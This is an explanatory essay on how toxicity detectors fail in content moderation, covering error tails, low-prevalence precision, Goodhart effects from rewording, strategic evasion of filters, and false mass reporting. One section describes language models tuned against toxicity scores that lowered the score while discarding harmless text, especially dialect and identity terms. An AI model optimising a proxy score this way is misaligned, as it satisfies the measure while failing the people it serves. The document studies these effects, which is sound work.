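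The result is much worse in the heavy-tailed example, which was constructed so that cases with low values of the goal tend to get the largest errors. As the threshold rises, the expected value of the goal among the cases above it falls to zero, its minimum. The top of a moderation queue would then hold the most harmless conversations on the site, and a moderator would find more toxic conversations by choosing at random. This one constructed example proves that such a reversal is possible but doesn't show how often it happens.

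### A quoted slur at the top of the queue

A detector might make its largest errors on harmless conversations. Suppose a forum has 10,000 threads, of which 100 are harmful, and a detector gives the harmful ones scores between 0.6 and 0.9. In 20 other threads, people quote a slur in order to object to it, and the detector gives each of these 0.95. All the remaining threads score low. The detector has badly misjudged only 0.2% of the harmless threads, which looks excellent in a summary. But a moderator who read the 20 highest-scoring threads would find no harmful ones, and would have to read the top 120 to find all 100.

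Detectors sometimes mistake rebuttals of hate speech for hate speech. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested several detectors on replies that experts had written to rebut hateful statements. One reply repeats the claim that Jews are born greedy to explain that it comes from medieval stereotypes. Perspective API's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of these replies (±7.5 percentage points), and OpenAI's GPT-4 flagged 8.9% (±5 points), both wide margins of error.

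There is some evidence that these mistakes have little effect on average toxicity. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) removed block quotes from replies that challenged hate, replaced common slurs with "person", and scored the replies again. The average barely changed, and the study concluded that people mention slurs too rarely to distort it much. But mistakes in 20 threads out of 10,000 would hardly move an average either, and those threads could still take up much of a queue that holds only the highest scores.

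A name can have a similar effect. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, found that a toxicity model gave "I hate Rihanna" a score of 0.69 and "I hate Justin Timberlake" a score of 0.90. A site with a threshold of 0.8 would flag only the second. They then replaced "he" or "she" in real online comments with the names of controversial people. The average change in score for each name was small, ranging from a drop of almost 0.02 to a rise of just over 0.03. Yet they estimate that roughly 10–40% of the sentences labelled toxic could change label after such a swap, including at high thresholds. The exact figures may not hold for newer models.

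These studies show that particular errors exist, but they don't establish how heavy the tail is. Strictly, it can't be heavy, because a score between 0 and 1 has a maximum, so the theorems about ever-higher thresholds don't literally apply. Kwa and colleagues make the same point about any bounded score, but add that one can behave like a heavy-tailed score over the range it covers. In practice, a moderator needs to know whether harmless threads crowd the top of the queue.

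To find out whether a detector's errors are manageable, researchers would have to draw random samples of threads from every band of scores, including the very highest, and have people judge them without seeing the scores. The errors are manageable if the share of harmful threads keeps rising all the way up, but not if it levels off or falls near the top. None of the studies above did this for a toxicity detector. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two reward models, which rate the answers of language models during training, and found them mostly consistent with light tails. But they had only the scores, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving them. They also suspect that the errors aren't independent of the goal.

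### A strong forecast of a rare event

False alarms can fill a queue even if no single error is very large. At a prevalence of 1%, they far outnumbered CRAFT's correct warnings, but CRAFT wrongly flagged 44% of civil conversations. Imran and colleagues' forecasting model for GitHub, in *Toxicity Ahead*, is a fairer test because it is far more accurate.

Their method uses a general-purpose language model twice. First, the model receives the comments in a thread and writes a short summary of how people are treating each other, covering their aims, tactics, shifts in tone and moments of tension, with instructions to leave out all technical content. Then the model receives only the summary and estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that the conversation will turn toxic. In the test, the model received nothing from the first toxic comment onwards.

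The test set contained 159 threads that turned toxic and 207 that didn't. With Qwen 2.5, a freely available language model, and a threshold of 0.3, the method had a recall of 0.862, which means it caught 137 of the 159 toxic threads and missed 22. Its precision was 0.945, so 8 of the 145 threads it flagged were false alarms. Those 8 were 3.9% of the non-toxic threads. In one of them, people were discussing changes to the repair turrets in a game, and the model mistook an exchange of views for a confrontation. The method's F1 was 0.901, while CRAFT's best F1 on the same threads was 0.580.

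In that test set 43% of the threads turned toxic, but the rate on GitHub itself is far lower. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) had a language model label 124,757 conversations, checked the doubtful ones by hand, and counted 946 toxic conversations, or 0.76%. An earlier estimate was 0.6%. Assuming a prevalence of 1% therefore makes the forecasting model look slightly better than it would on GitHub.

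At that prevalence, 100 of every 10,000 threads would be toxic, and the model would catch about 86 of them. It would also flag 3.9% of the other 9,900, or about 383 threads. Precision would fall from 94.5% to about 18% (86 of the 469 flagged threads). The table repeats the calculation for each threshold that Imran and colleagues tested.

| Threshold | Recall | False alarms in test (of 207) | True flags per 10,000 | False flags per 10,000 | Precision at 1% prevalence |
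|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 200 | 100 | 9,565 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 86.2% | 8 | 86 | 383 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 47.8% | 1 | 48 | 48 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 32.7% | 1 | 33 | 48 | 41% |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 would make the detector miss more than half of all toxic threads. Half the flagged threads would then be toxic, which could help moderators who are short of time, but that 50% figure is based on a single false alarm. The 18% precision at 0.3 is also rough, because it is based on only 8 false alarms. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 7%, which would put precision between about 10% and 30%.

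Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers both precision and recall. The model misses another 24 toxic threads in the test set and still flags the one harmless thread it flagged before. That thread must therefore have scored at least 0.7, higher than two-thirds of the threads that did turn toxic. One thread can't establish how heavy the tail is, but a stricter threshold doesn't remove this kind of error.

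The model did less well on an older collection of 308 GitHub threads, 65 of them toxic. Its best F1 there was 0.797, with a precision of 0.753 and a recall of 0.846. It wrongly flagged 18 of the 243 non-toxic threads, or 7.4%. If only 1% of threads were toxic, and recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, precision would fall to about 10%. The older collection came from locked or flagged discussions, so its non-toxic threads may have been unusually tense, and ordinary threads might cause fewer false alarms.

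Monitoring live conversations would be harder than either test. The model judged each thread once, and the researchers stopped the toxic threads just before the first toxic comment, which nobody can do while a conversation is still going on. Imran and colleagues suggest running the model hourly on fast-moving threads and after every new comment on slower ones, which would give each harmless thread many chances to cross the threshold. The main test also left out threads that turned toxic without warning, so recall on all toxic threads would be lower than 86%.

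A detector can have high precision even when fewer than 1% of conversations are toxic, if it wrongly flags only a few harmless ones in every 10,000. Rahman and colleagues used a fairly small language model, Ministral, to find toxicity that people had already posted. It labelled 805 of 124,757 conversations toxic, and the team's checks suggest that only about 5% of those labels were wrong. However, the checkers could see the model's answer and explanation, at least for the doubtful cases, which may have made them more likely to agree. Forecasting toxicity is harder, because many tense conversations never turn toxic.

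### Finding harm and measuring it

A moderator who read all 469 flagged threads would find 86 of the 100 toxic ones, a precision of 18%. Without the model, most moderators would read at random or wait for complaints, and reading 469 threads at random would find only about 5 toxic ones. If each false alarm takes only a minute to read, the model is well worth using at this precision.

The trade-off is worse if the software acts by itself. Imran and colleagues propose that scores between 0.3 and 0.7 could trigger a bot that reminds people to be civil. In their test, 85 of the 159 toxic threads and 7 of the 207 non-toxic ones fell in that range. At 1% prevalence, the bot would send reminders to about 53 threads that were about to turn toxic and 335 that weren't, out of every 10,000 threads. About six in seven reminders would go to people who didn't need one, and some of them would probably take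 offence.

The number of flags is also a bad measure of the amount of harm. A site that treated every flagged thread as toxic would report a rate of 4.7% when the true rate was 1%. It would also underestimate changes. If toxicity halved, from 100 threads in 10,000 to 50, the model would catch about 43 of the 50 and raise about 385 false alarms. Flags would fall from 469 to 428, and the site would report a 9% improvement.

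## When the wording changes and the hostility stays

A site that counts flags has a reason to reduce them, and it can do so by persuading people to reword their comments. For example, one Wikipedia editor might be about to tell another, "You never read the sources before you revert someone," then see a warning and change the comment to "Some editors revert people without reading the sources."

The new version contains neither "you" nor "never", so a detector that relied on those words would give it a lower score. But the other editor knows who "some editors" are, and neither the accusation nor the reason for the argument has changed.

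### A cue can predict a fight without causing it

This is the causal form of Goodhart's law, and a small example shows how misleading it can be. Suppose a forum has 1,000 threads. Somebody is angry in 100 of them, and half of those derail. None of the 900 calm threads derail. A cue appears in 80 of the angry threads and 180 of the calm ones, but it makes no difference to which angry threads derail.

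Of the 260 threads with the cue, 40 (15.4%) derail, compared with 10 of the 740 without it (1.4%). The cue is an excellent predictor, but getting rid of it would not cut derailments across the forum from 5% to 1.4%. If everybody deleted the cue, 50 threads would still derail, because 100 threads would still have an angry person in them. A detector that relied on the cue would now miss all 50.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe several ways an intervention can break the link between a measure and a goal. Rewording is an example of what they call intermediary intervention. Hostility affects the wording and the wording affects the score, so if a site controls the wording, the score no longer indicates hostility. More crudely, a site could change the score directly, like a teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them anything. A site could also act on something that causes both the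 wording and the fights, for example by closing a heated topic overnight. That might do some good, but the scores of the remaining threads would then be worse at predicting which ones will derail. In all these cases, the detector could have been accurate before the intervention.

The example assumes that the cue is only a symptom of hostility. But if "you never" itself angers the other person, removing it should prevent some fights. Zhang and colleagues suspected that "you" does sometimes make things worse, so experiments are needed to find out whether rewording helps.

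### A browser tool that warns people while they type

Chang and colleagues built ConvoWizard, a Chrome extension that warns ChangeMyView users about tension while they write a reply. It uses CRAFT, the forecasting model from the Wikipedia prototype. When a user clicks "reply", ConvoWizard scores the existing thread and shows a red warning if the score is above 0.55. It then rescores the thread every five seconds with the unfinished reply included. A reddish box means the draft may increase the tension. If the thread was already tense, a green box means the draft may reduce the tension.

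The researchers ran the study with the forum's moderators. In the first phase, 47 people used the tool for 30 days and completed a survey. The second phase lasted 60 days, and 14 people finished it. This time the tool showed its warnings on only about half of the posts, chosen at random. The researchers matched each interaction (one person drafting one reply) that had warnings to one that didn't, by the same person and in a thread with a similar starting risk, which gave them 334 pairs.

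The table counts a thread as tense if its score was high enough for a warning before the person began to write.

| | Tense, no warnings | Tense, warnings | Calm, no warnings | Calm, warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drafting time (seconds) | 174.2 | 189.5 | 124.3 | 133.4 |
| Correlation between time and risk score | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| Comments classed as formal | 81.8% | 87.1% | 92.8% | 92.1% |
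| Sentences that are questions | 15.3% | 20.4% | 11.6% | 14.3% |

In tense threads, people spent about 9% more time on a reply when the warnings were on, although their replies were no longer than usual. They also wrote more formally and asked more questions. All three differences were statistically significant. The correlations show that the risk score in these threads tended to rise slightly as people wrote without warnings and fall slightly as they wrote with them.

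These effects are small, and both correlations in tense threads are close to zero. With the warnings, drafting time rose 9% in tense threads and 7% in calm ones, where Chang and colleagues had expected no effect. The increase in calm threads was not statistically significant, but it was close enough to the increase in tense threads that the contrast is weak evidence that people were reacting to warnings about tension. In calm threads, the risk score also fell more consistently without the tool's help than with it.

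The small number of participants is another problem. The statistical tests treated every interaction as independent, so a few people with unusual habits could have strongly influenced the results. The participants had also all volunteered for a study about civility.

In the survey, 29 of the 47 users said the tool had at least sometimes warned them about a reply that clearly wouldn't increase tension, while 16 said it had at least sometimes missed one that clearly would. One person reported that the tool always showed red for discussions about a particular slur, and that quoting someone else's tense remark affected it as much as writing one. P37 complained that it "seemed to say everything was in danger of tension".

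### Reflection or score-chasing

Chang and colleagues see signs in these results that people reflect after a warning and de-escalate by finding a calmer way to make their point. Some of the survey answers support this. P26 didn't always read the earlier comments in a thread, but went back and read them all after a warning. Of the 35 people who remembered seeing the box for their draft change, 19 said it had helped them avoid a fight, and 19 said it had stopped them from posting something they might have regretted.

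A sceptic could say the same results show users chasing a better score. P18 avoided words that seemed to set off the tool, whether or not the message was confrontational, and said that "you" could be changed "without changing the meat of my messages". P35 said, "I kept rewording my reply until it stopped showing up orange," and added that the resulting replies were usually "too wishy-washy to change anyone's view", which is a serious drawback on a forum whose purpose is to change views. In the survey, 29 people said that a minor change to their draft had at least sometimes changed the warning.

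Individual users can be hard to classify. P18 also thought the tool caught phrasing that might have had an unintended effect on the reader. Keeping the "meat" of a message isn't necessarily a sign of hostility, since tactful people do the same when they disagree with someone.

The falling risk score can't show whether replies became less hostile, because CRAFT produced both the score and the warnings. Anyone who edited a draft until the warning disappeared would have lowered the score, even if the hostility remained. The language measures are also weak evidence. The formula for formality subtracts the frequency of pronouns, so deleting a "you" makes a comment count as more formal. More questions may not mean more curiosity, since Zhang and colleagues found that conversations that later derailed were more likely to open with a direct question.

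A better measure would be what happened next in the thread. Because the tool assigned its warnings at random, researchers could compare how often moderators later removed a hostile comment from threads with and without warnings. People who didn't know whether the tool had been on could also rate the replies that followed. Chang and colleagues left these effects, and whether the edited replies were less persuasive, to future work.

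The study was probably too small to answer such questions. If moderators normally remove a later comment in 5% of tense threads and the warnings halve that rate, researchers would need about 900 interactions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### When other people judge the edited text

In *RECAST*, Wright, Shaikh and colleagues (2021) tested score-chasing more directly. Their tool displays a toxicity score that changes as the user types, highlights the words that contribute to it, and suggests replacements that would lower it. Fifty people each edited four comments from Wikipedia or Twitter in an ordinary text editor, then four more with the tool. The detector still classed 9.9% of the comments edited in the text editor as toxic, but only 2.4% of those edited with the tool.

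Another 1,458 people compared the two kinds of edit without being told which was which. On average, they found the comments edited with the tool *more* toxic than the others. They thought both kinds of edit preserved the meaning equally often, about 60% of the time, so the tool's users hadn't simply stayed closer to a nasty original. The tool's one advantage was that people using it were less likely to make a comment worse.

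One participant tested the detector with their own sentences. It rated an affectionate remark about a friend that included a swear word as 100% toxic, but a politely worded hope that somebody wouldn't wake up tomorrow as only 2% toxic.

Wright and colleagues explain their result with Goodhart's law, which fits. However, every participant used the ordinary editor first, so boredom could account for some of the difference. Participants were also paid to edit strangers' comments, whereas ConvoWizard's users were writing to people who might answer them, and ConvoWizard didn't suggest replacement words. RECAST therefore shows that people can improve a score while doing a worse job of improving the text, but not that ConvoWizard's users did so.

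Rewording can also do some good. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,574 people for online chats and paired those who disagreed about American gun laws. In randomly chosen chats, the language model GPT-3 offered one person new versions of their messages. These restated the other person's point, acknowledged that the other person's view was legitimate, or were simply more polite. People accepted two-thirds of the suggestions, and the topics they discussed didn't change.

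Afterwards, the partners of people who had received suggestions rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats did, on measures such as feeling heard and respected. The ConvoWizard study lacks this kind of evidence, which comes from the conversation partner rather than from the software that suggested the changes. The result also counts against the idea that wording is only a symptom.

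But GPT-3's suggestions often added an acknowledgement or a courtesy, while someone who deletes "you" to get rid of a warning adds neither. The researchers found no lasting effect when they contacted participants again nearly three months later, and they didn't measure whether fights became less common.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), a newer experiment, had less encouraging results. It tested several AI writing aids, including one that gave feedback on comments, and found that they led people to write more but could lower the quality of the human conversation that followed.

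### Language models that learned to score low

A person might try five or six versions of a comment before giving up, but software can optimise a score over millions of documents, which makes any gap between the score and what it is meant to measure easier to see. In 2021, two groups of researchers studied this gap in language models, programs that write by predicting the next word, based on large amounts of text they have learned from. Models at the time often produced abuse because they had learned from web pages that contained it, and developers were using toxicity detectors to make them less abusive.

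In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind tried three methods of making a language model less toxic. The first removed documents with high Perspective scores from the training data. The second generated up to four continuations of a text and kept one that a second detector scored low. The third steered the model away from toxic wording as it generated text.

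In the test, each model wrote 25 continuations of every sentence beginning it was given. The ordinary model produced at least one continuation that scored above 0.5 on Perspective for 44% of the harmless beginnings and 87% of the toxic ones. Strictly filtering the training data and selecting low-scoring continuations together cut those figures to 1% and 8%.

Lowering the Perspective score did make the text less toxic, according to human raters. But after the strongest interventions, they judged most of the continuations that still scored high to be false alarms. Among the high-scoring texts from the model with the most strictly filtered training data, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

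Part of this is again due to low prevalence and would happen even if the method worked well. But a developer who kept lowering the score from that point would mostly be removing harmless text. Welbl and colleagues were unsure whether people would find the result less toxic.

The model had already lost some harmless text to these methods. The strictest filter threw out 78% of the training documents. The ordinary model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering made its predictions worse for both, and more so for women. Its predictions also worsened more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in English associated with white Americans.

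The score was misleading even for the filtered model's continuations of those tweets. At least one continuation scored above 0.5 for 22% of the tweets in African-American English, compared with 14% of the others. Human raters found similarly low toxicity in the continuations of both groups, although they rated only 100 samples for each combination of model and dialect.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found larger losses in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The study measured perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step. Higher perplexity means worse predictions. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for harmless tweets in White-aligned English, and by 4.3 for harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

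Another method steered the model with adjustable strength. Before any steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high for African-American English as for White-aligned English. At the strongest setting tested, it was almost 400 times as high. Crowdworkers also noticed that the steered models, though less toxic, went off topic more when they had to continue a tweet in African-American English.

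Xu and colleagues trace these losses to the detectors' training data. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so words such as "gay" appear unusually often in comments labelled toxic. Crowdworkers who don't know African-American English also mistake it for abuse. Because the word "gay" doesn't itself make a comment abusive, a program that avoided it to lower its toxicity score would lose ordinary sentences about gay people and could still produce abuse that used other words.

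### What has changed since 2021

Those models are long obsolete, but developers still filter training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on samples of web pages and counted how many sentences each one removed that named particular groups of people. A common list of banned words removed 4.2% of the sentences that named Western women and 2.3% of those that named Western men. Perspective removed nearly equal shares, 0.13% and 0.11%.

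By this measure, a word list does more damage than Perspective. But the test covered only people's names, not dialect or words such as "gay", where the 2021 studies found the largest losses. It is also hard to know which filters the leading companies now use. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones tend to describe filtering only in general terms.

Developers now also train language models with reward models. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 of these, using software to translate questions and answers into African American Language, another name for the dialect in the earlier studies. On the translated text, the reward models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average. All 17 also scored answers in mainstream English higher than the translated versions.

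Clumsy translation may explain some of that. When Mire and colleagues used human-written text, slightly more of the reward models favoured African American Language than favoured mainstream English. The bias may have carried over to the newer kind of score, but the evidence is more mixed than in 2021.

Some researchers have become more suspicious of toxicity scores. *DSCD* (2025), which proposes a new way of steering models, reports that its ordinary classifier recognised only certain words, not the meaning of a text. The researchers therefore used GPT-4o as a second judge, to check that they hadn't just removed toxic words and left harmful content in place. Their method did less well when GPT-4o judged it, but it still made the output safer. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) uses language models themselves to recognise toxic text, and found that models trained to follow instructions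 did this better than models without that training.

Other researchers still rely mainly on the older kind of score. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) trains models on texts rewritten to be less toxic while keeping their original meaning. Its main measures are those Welbl and colleagues used, with 25 continuations and a threshold of 0.5, except that the scores come from Detoxify instead of Perspective. A lower score for a rewritten text could mean that it now makes a reasonable point without the abuse or that it makes an abusive point more politely, and somebody would have to read the text to find out which.

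## How people avoid or exploit a known detector

ConvoWizard's users reworded their drafts in response to the tool even though it had no power over them. People, including those who intend to be hostile, have more to gain from a low score when a high one can hold back their comment or bring in a moderator.

### The price of getting past a rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats this as a game between a player who sets a rule and a player who wants to pass it. Its opening example is school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, but if a school selected pupils by the number of books at home, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

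On a moderated forum, the game would go like this:

1. The site chooses a rule for flagging comments, knowing that people will respond to it.
2. A writer who knows the rule checks a comment against it, and posts the comment unchanged if it passes.
3. If the comment would get a flag, the writer looks for the cheapest change that would avoid one.
4. The writer makes that change if it costs less than a flag would, and otherwise posts the original.

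The site succeeds if its decision is right about the original comment, since the edit hasn't changed what the writer is trying to do. In the model, passing is worth 1 to the writer and a flag is worth −1, so escaping a flag gains them 2. If x is the original comment, y is the cheapest version that passes, and c(x, y) is the cost of changing one into the other, the writer edits only when

c(x, y) < 2

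The main drawback of changing a message to avoid a detector is lost usefulness rather than effort. A spammer can delete a link to malware in a second, but the message is then useless to them.

This can happen even if the site keeps its rule secret. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is a weak defence, because details leak and outsiders can often work out the rule from the site's decisions.

Suppose a forum has 1,000 members, 100 of whom are harassing someone. The site could flag members who use a certain banned word, or members who show a pattern of behaviour, such as following one person from thread to thread to argue with them. A harasser loses 0.1 units of benefit by replacing the word, because another word hurts about as much, but loses 3 by giving up the pattern, because that means leaving the victim alone. Suppose also that 50 of the 60 harassers who use the word know about the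 rule, while the harmless members who use it don't.

| | Harassers flagged | Harmless members flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned word, before anyone adapts | 60 | 30 | 67% | 60% |
| Banned word, afterwards | 10 | 30 | 25% | 10% |
| Pattern, before anyone adapts | 50 | 45 | 53% | 50% |
| Pattern, afterwards | 50 | 45 | 53% | 50% |

A site that picked its cues by testing them on past comments would choose the banned word, which looks like the better cue on that data but is about to fail.

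If the site raised its penalties until escaping a flag was worth 4, harassers would find it worthwhile to give up the pattern of following their victims around as well. That is what the site wanted, but it works only while harassers have no easier way to hide the pattern.

Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian site that recommends places to visit. They scored how hard each feature is for a spammer to change, giving 0.1 to features that can be changed freely, such as the number of words, and 1 to features such as the number of followers. A rule designed around these scores beat a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little, and even when the assumed scores were somewhat wrong. However, the researchers simulated the spammers' responses and call their scores rather arbitrary, so the test supports the method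 only if real spammers behave roughly as the model predicts.

Finding the best rule can also be very hard. Hardt and colleagues have an efficient method for simple cost functions, but they proved that for more general ones even finding a close approximation is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still describes the general problem as intractable.

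### What sincere writers pay

A site can also respond to disguised hostility by lowering its threshold, so that it flags milder comments too. Suppose it wants to flag every comment that would have scored 0.8 or more without editing. Suppose also that escaping a flag is worth 2 to the writer, and each 0.1 cut in a comment's score leaves the writer worse off by 0.5. Writers will then cut their scores by anything less than 0.4 to escape a flag. With the threshold at 0.8, even a comment that started at the maximum of 1 would escape.

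To catch the comments it wants, the site must lower its threshold to 0.4. A comment that started at 0.8 would then need an edit that takes 2 units of effort, which isn't worth it, while milder comments can still get through. For simple measures of effort, Hardt and colleagues' solution works this way, shifting the threshold by the largest score change that people would find worth making.

The site now flags exactly the right comments, but everyone whose comment first scored between 0.4 and 0.8 has to edit it to avoid a flag. Someone who wrote a blunt but sincere comment that scored 0.6 has to spend 1 unit of effort on editing, when before the change they spent none.

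In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the social burden as the average cost of passing for people who deserve to pass. Under fairly broad assumptions about costs, they proved that tightening a rule never reduces this burden. The burden always rises if a site becomes more accurate than it would be by ignoring people's efforts to pass.

The burden can also be uneven. Suppose rewording takes one person twice as much effort, perhaps because they are writing in their second language. Lowering a comment's score from 0.6 to 0.4 is then too much work for them, so they get a flag for a comment that somebody else could have fixed. Milli and colleagues proved that this kind of gap between groups grows or stays the same as the rule tightens. They suggest a compromise between ignoring evasion and doing everything possible to defeat it. They also suggest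 tightening a rule gradually, because people take time to learn how to get round it. Self-published romance authors, for example, traded advice in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations.

How much a flag hurts sincere writers depends a lot on what happens next. If a moderator reads the comment within minutes and leaves it alone, the writer may never know it was flagged. If the software holds the comment back, as AutoMod does on Twitch, the writer has to reword it or wait.

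### Banned tags, fan slang and filtered chats

In 2012, Instagram stopped showing search results for some of the tags on pro-eating-disorder posts, which present anorexia and bulimia as reasonable ways to live. It added warnings and links to help to other tags. Stevie Chancellor and other researchers at Georgia Tech studied 2.5 million of these posts from 2011 to 2014. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), people mostly stopped using the banned tags and switched to close variants. They created an average of 40 variants for each of the 17 moderated tags, and 107 for one of them.

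Posts with the new tags got 15 to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the original tags. The researchers also found that posts with the new tags discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community did. Munmun De Choudhury, one of the researchers, suggested that the variants gave people more to find, since a search that used to turn up one tag now turned up dozens.

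Georgia Tech concluded that banning words had made things worse, but these figures don't establish that. The people who learned the new tags may have been the most committed members, who would have liked and commented more anyway, and nobody can observe how the community would have developed without the ban. The figures do show that the banned tags soon became a poor guide to where the community was, and some of its most distressed members may have been using tags that Instagram wasn't monitoring.

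Avoiding moderators may not have been the only reason for the new spellings. *Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) examined more than two million posts from the same kind of community and found that altered spelling became more common over time and that newcomers drove the change. Distinctive spelling can help a group build solidarity, so some newcomers may have used it simply to fit in.

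More recent evidence comes from fans of otome games, which are romance games aimed mainly at women. In *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 620,045 posts about these and other games from Reddit and Weibo, a Chinese social network. They used language models to find toxic posts and identify the toxic wording. Slang, abbreviations or other altered wording appeared in 39.89% of the distinct toxic expressions on Weibo, compared with 22.77% on Reddit.

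Most of the Weibo expressions weren't obviously attempts to avoid detection. Slang and memes made up 26.49% of them, and substitutions that disguise a sensitive word only 5.03%. But the sample excludes any post that the language models failed to detect, so the true share of altered wording could be higher.

Toxic posts on Weibo generally drew fewer likes and comments than other posts. But among the 24,311 toxic posts there, the 16,700 with altered wording received an average of 26.76 comments, compared with 8.37 for the rest. They were also reposted more than twice as often. This may be because Weibo makes openly toxic posts less visible and altered wording avoids this. Or insiders' slang may be most common in big quarrels between groups of fans, which attract comments regardless of wording. A few enormous threads could also raise the average. The study found a correlation, which isn't enough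 to separate these explanations.

Familiarity with the slang made a big difference to detection. On the hand-labelled Weibo posts, Perspective API had an F1 of 0.45 and OpenAI's moderation service 0.18. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model given instructions and five examples, reached 0.82. When a detector recognises what a new word means, substituting it for the old one is less useful, and the writer has to weaken the insult more to avoid detection. Slang keeps changing, though, so a detector that does well on posts from 2024 and 2025 may do worse on next year's posts.

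For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Hasan and their colleagues (2026) recorded about 2 million chat messages from 105,214 users in four games on Roblox, an online gaming platform with many users under 18. Roblox filters messages before other players see them. The filter removed isolated explicit terms but often missed harm that built up over a conversation, including grooming and bullying.

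They also followed 94 users whose messages Roblox had filtered before, and found that these users kept adjusting their wording in response. This fits Hardt and colleagues' warning about secrecy, since users can learn something about the rule from every message that gets filtered. We can't infer how common this behaviour is, because the researchers deliberately picked people who had already triggered the filter.

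### Staying polite until somebody else swears

Some people do harm without writing a comment that a detector would score highly. Wikipedia's articles are supposed to be neutral, and its editors use the term "POV pushing" (short for "point of view") for persistent attempts to tilt an article towards one side. Civil POV pushers do this politely, repeating the same objection, for weeks if necessary, until their opponents give up or swear.

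Suppose two editors, a pusher and an opponent, write ten comments each. All of the pusher's comments score 0.1 for toxicity, and so do the opponent's first nine. The opponent's tenth contains a swear word and scores 0.9. A detector that scores comments one at a time will flag only that comment. Averaging each person's scores doesn't help, because the opponent's average is 0.18 and the pusher's is 0.1.

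A forecasting model such as CRAFT uses the whole thread, so it might give a warning before the swearing starts. But in this thread, a high forecast mostly means that the opponent is likely to lose their temper, so a moderator who responds by looking for the angriest person will find the opponent.

Wikipedia's rule against sanctioning anyone before an offence adds to the problem because a tenth polite objection, unlike a swear word, looks like an offence only to someone who has read the other nine. The administrators whom Schluger and colleagues interviewed regarded civil discussion as a means to good articles and an environment in which editors would stay. Civil POV pushing can damage both while the discussion still looks healthy.

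In terms of Hardt and colleagues' game, staying polite takes the pusher almost no effort, since they never needed to be rude. Besides avoiding a flag, they can end up with one less person to argue with if an administrator blocks their opponent. Heavier penalties for swearing would therefore make this tactic more rewarding, although they might still be worth having for unprovoked insults.

Persistence would be harder to hide, because a POV pusher has to keep repeating the objection. Software could count how often one person returns to the same dispute. But an editor who is right and outnumbered may return just as often, and a moderator can't tell the two apart without understanding the subject. There don't seem to be any figures on how common civil POV pushing is, or on how often the provoked editor is punished instead.

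### Reporting an opponent

Most large sites also let users report a post, which can bring it to a moderator's attention even if its toxicity score is low. People can use this against their opponents. If a review queue puts the most reported posts first, a harmless post that 30 people have agreed to report will rank above a real threat that only two people saw.

*Cleaning Up the Streets* (Zhang, Montague and Jhaver, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people who had recently reported something on social media. One said that hateful groups had got friends and colleagues suspended by all reporting the same account for spam or some other invented offence. Another recalled trolls who worked together to get accounts suspended because they felt the owners didn't belong in a community. Both stories are second-hand, and nobody in the study admitted to making false reports. The paper also cites a case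 study of Weibo, where fans of Chinese celebrities openly organised mass reports of posts that criticised their idols.

Organised reporting isn't necessarily abusive. One interviewee's friend asked a group chat to help report something that was upsetting her. Large numbers of Taylor Swift's fans reported faked pornographic images of her on X. A site that ignored every sudden burst of reports would have ignored the fans' reports too.

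It is also hard to tell coordination from agreement. In the otome study, the researchers found 191 groups of nearly identical posts that included at least one toxic post. About half of these groups had wording that looked like a template or a near-copy, but the researchers couldn't establish that anyone had coordinated them. One group seemed to come from people who had independently reacted the same way. Reports would be even harder to assess, since they often consist of little more than a choice from a menu.

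Reporting a post takes a few clicks, so people can easily manipulate the number of reports. Milli and colleagues make a similar point about likes, which may help predict how good a page is but should carry little weight once people start gaming them. A site could send a post to a moderator after the first credible report and give later reports much less influence over its place in the queue. False reports would still waste the moderator's time, but they would be much less likely to harm the target as long as someone read the post before acting.

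### When coded language protects harmless speech

People who have nothing hostile to say may also use coded language, because they expect a detector to misjudge them. They have good reason to expect this, since AutoMod often held back supportive messages that contained sensitive words in the Twitch audit. Someone who wants to talk about being gay, or about recovering from abuse, may then avoid the obvious words to get past the detector, as a bully would. In Milli and colleagues' terms, this effort is part of the social burden.

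It is much less clear how much coded language protects legitimate speech. It is plausible that much of it does, but this is unproven. The otome figures cover only expressions from posts that a language model had already classed as toxic. The Instagram studies concern communities that formed around a harmful subject, although people also went there for support. Researchers could find out by taking a random sample of posts that contain coded words and asking people who know the community to judge what each writer meant.

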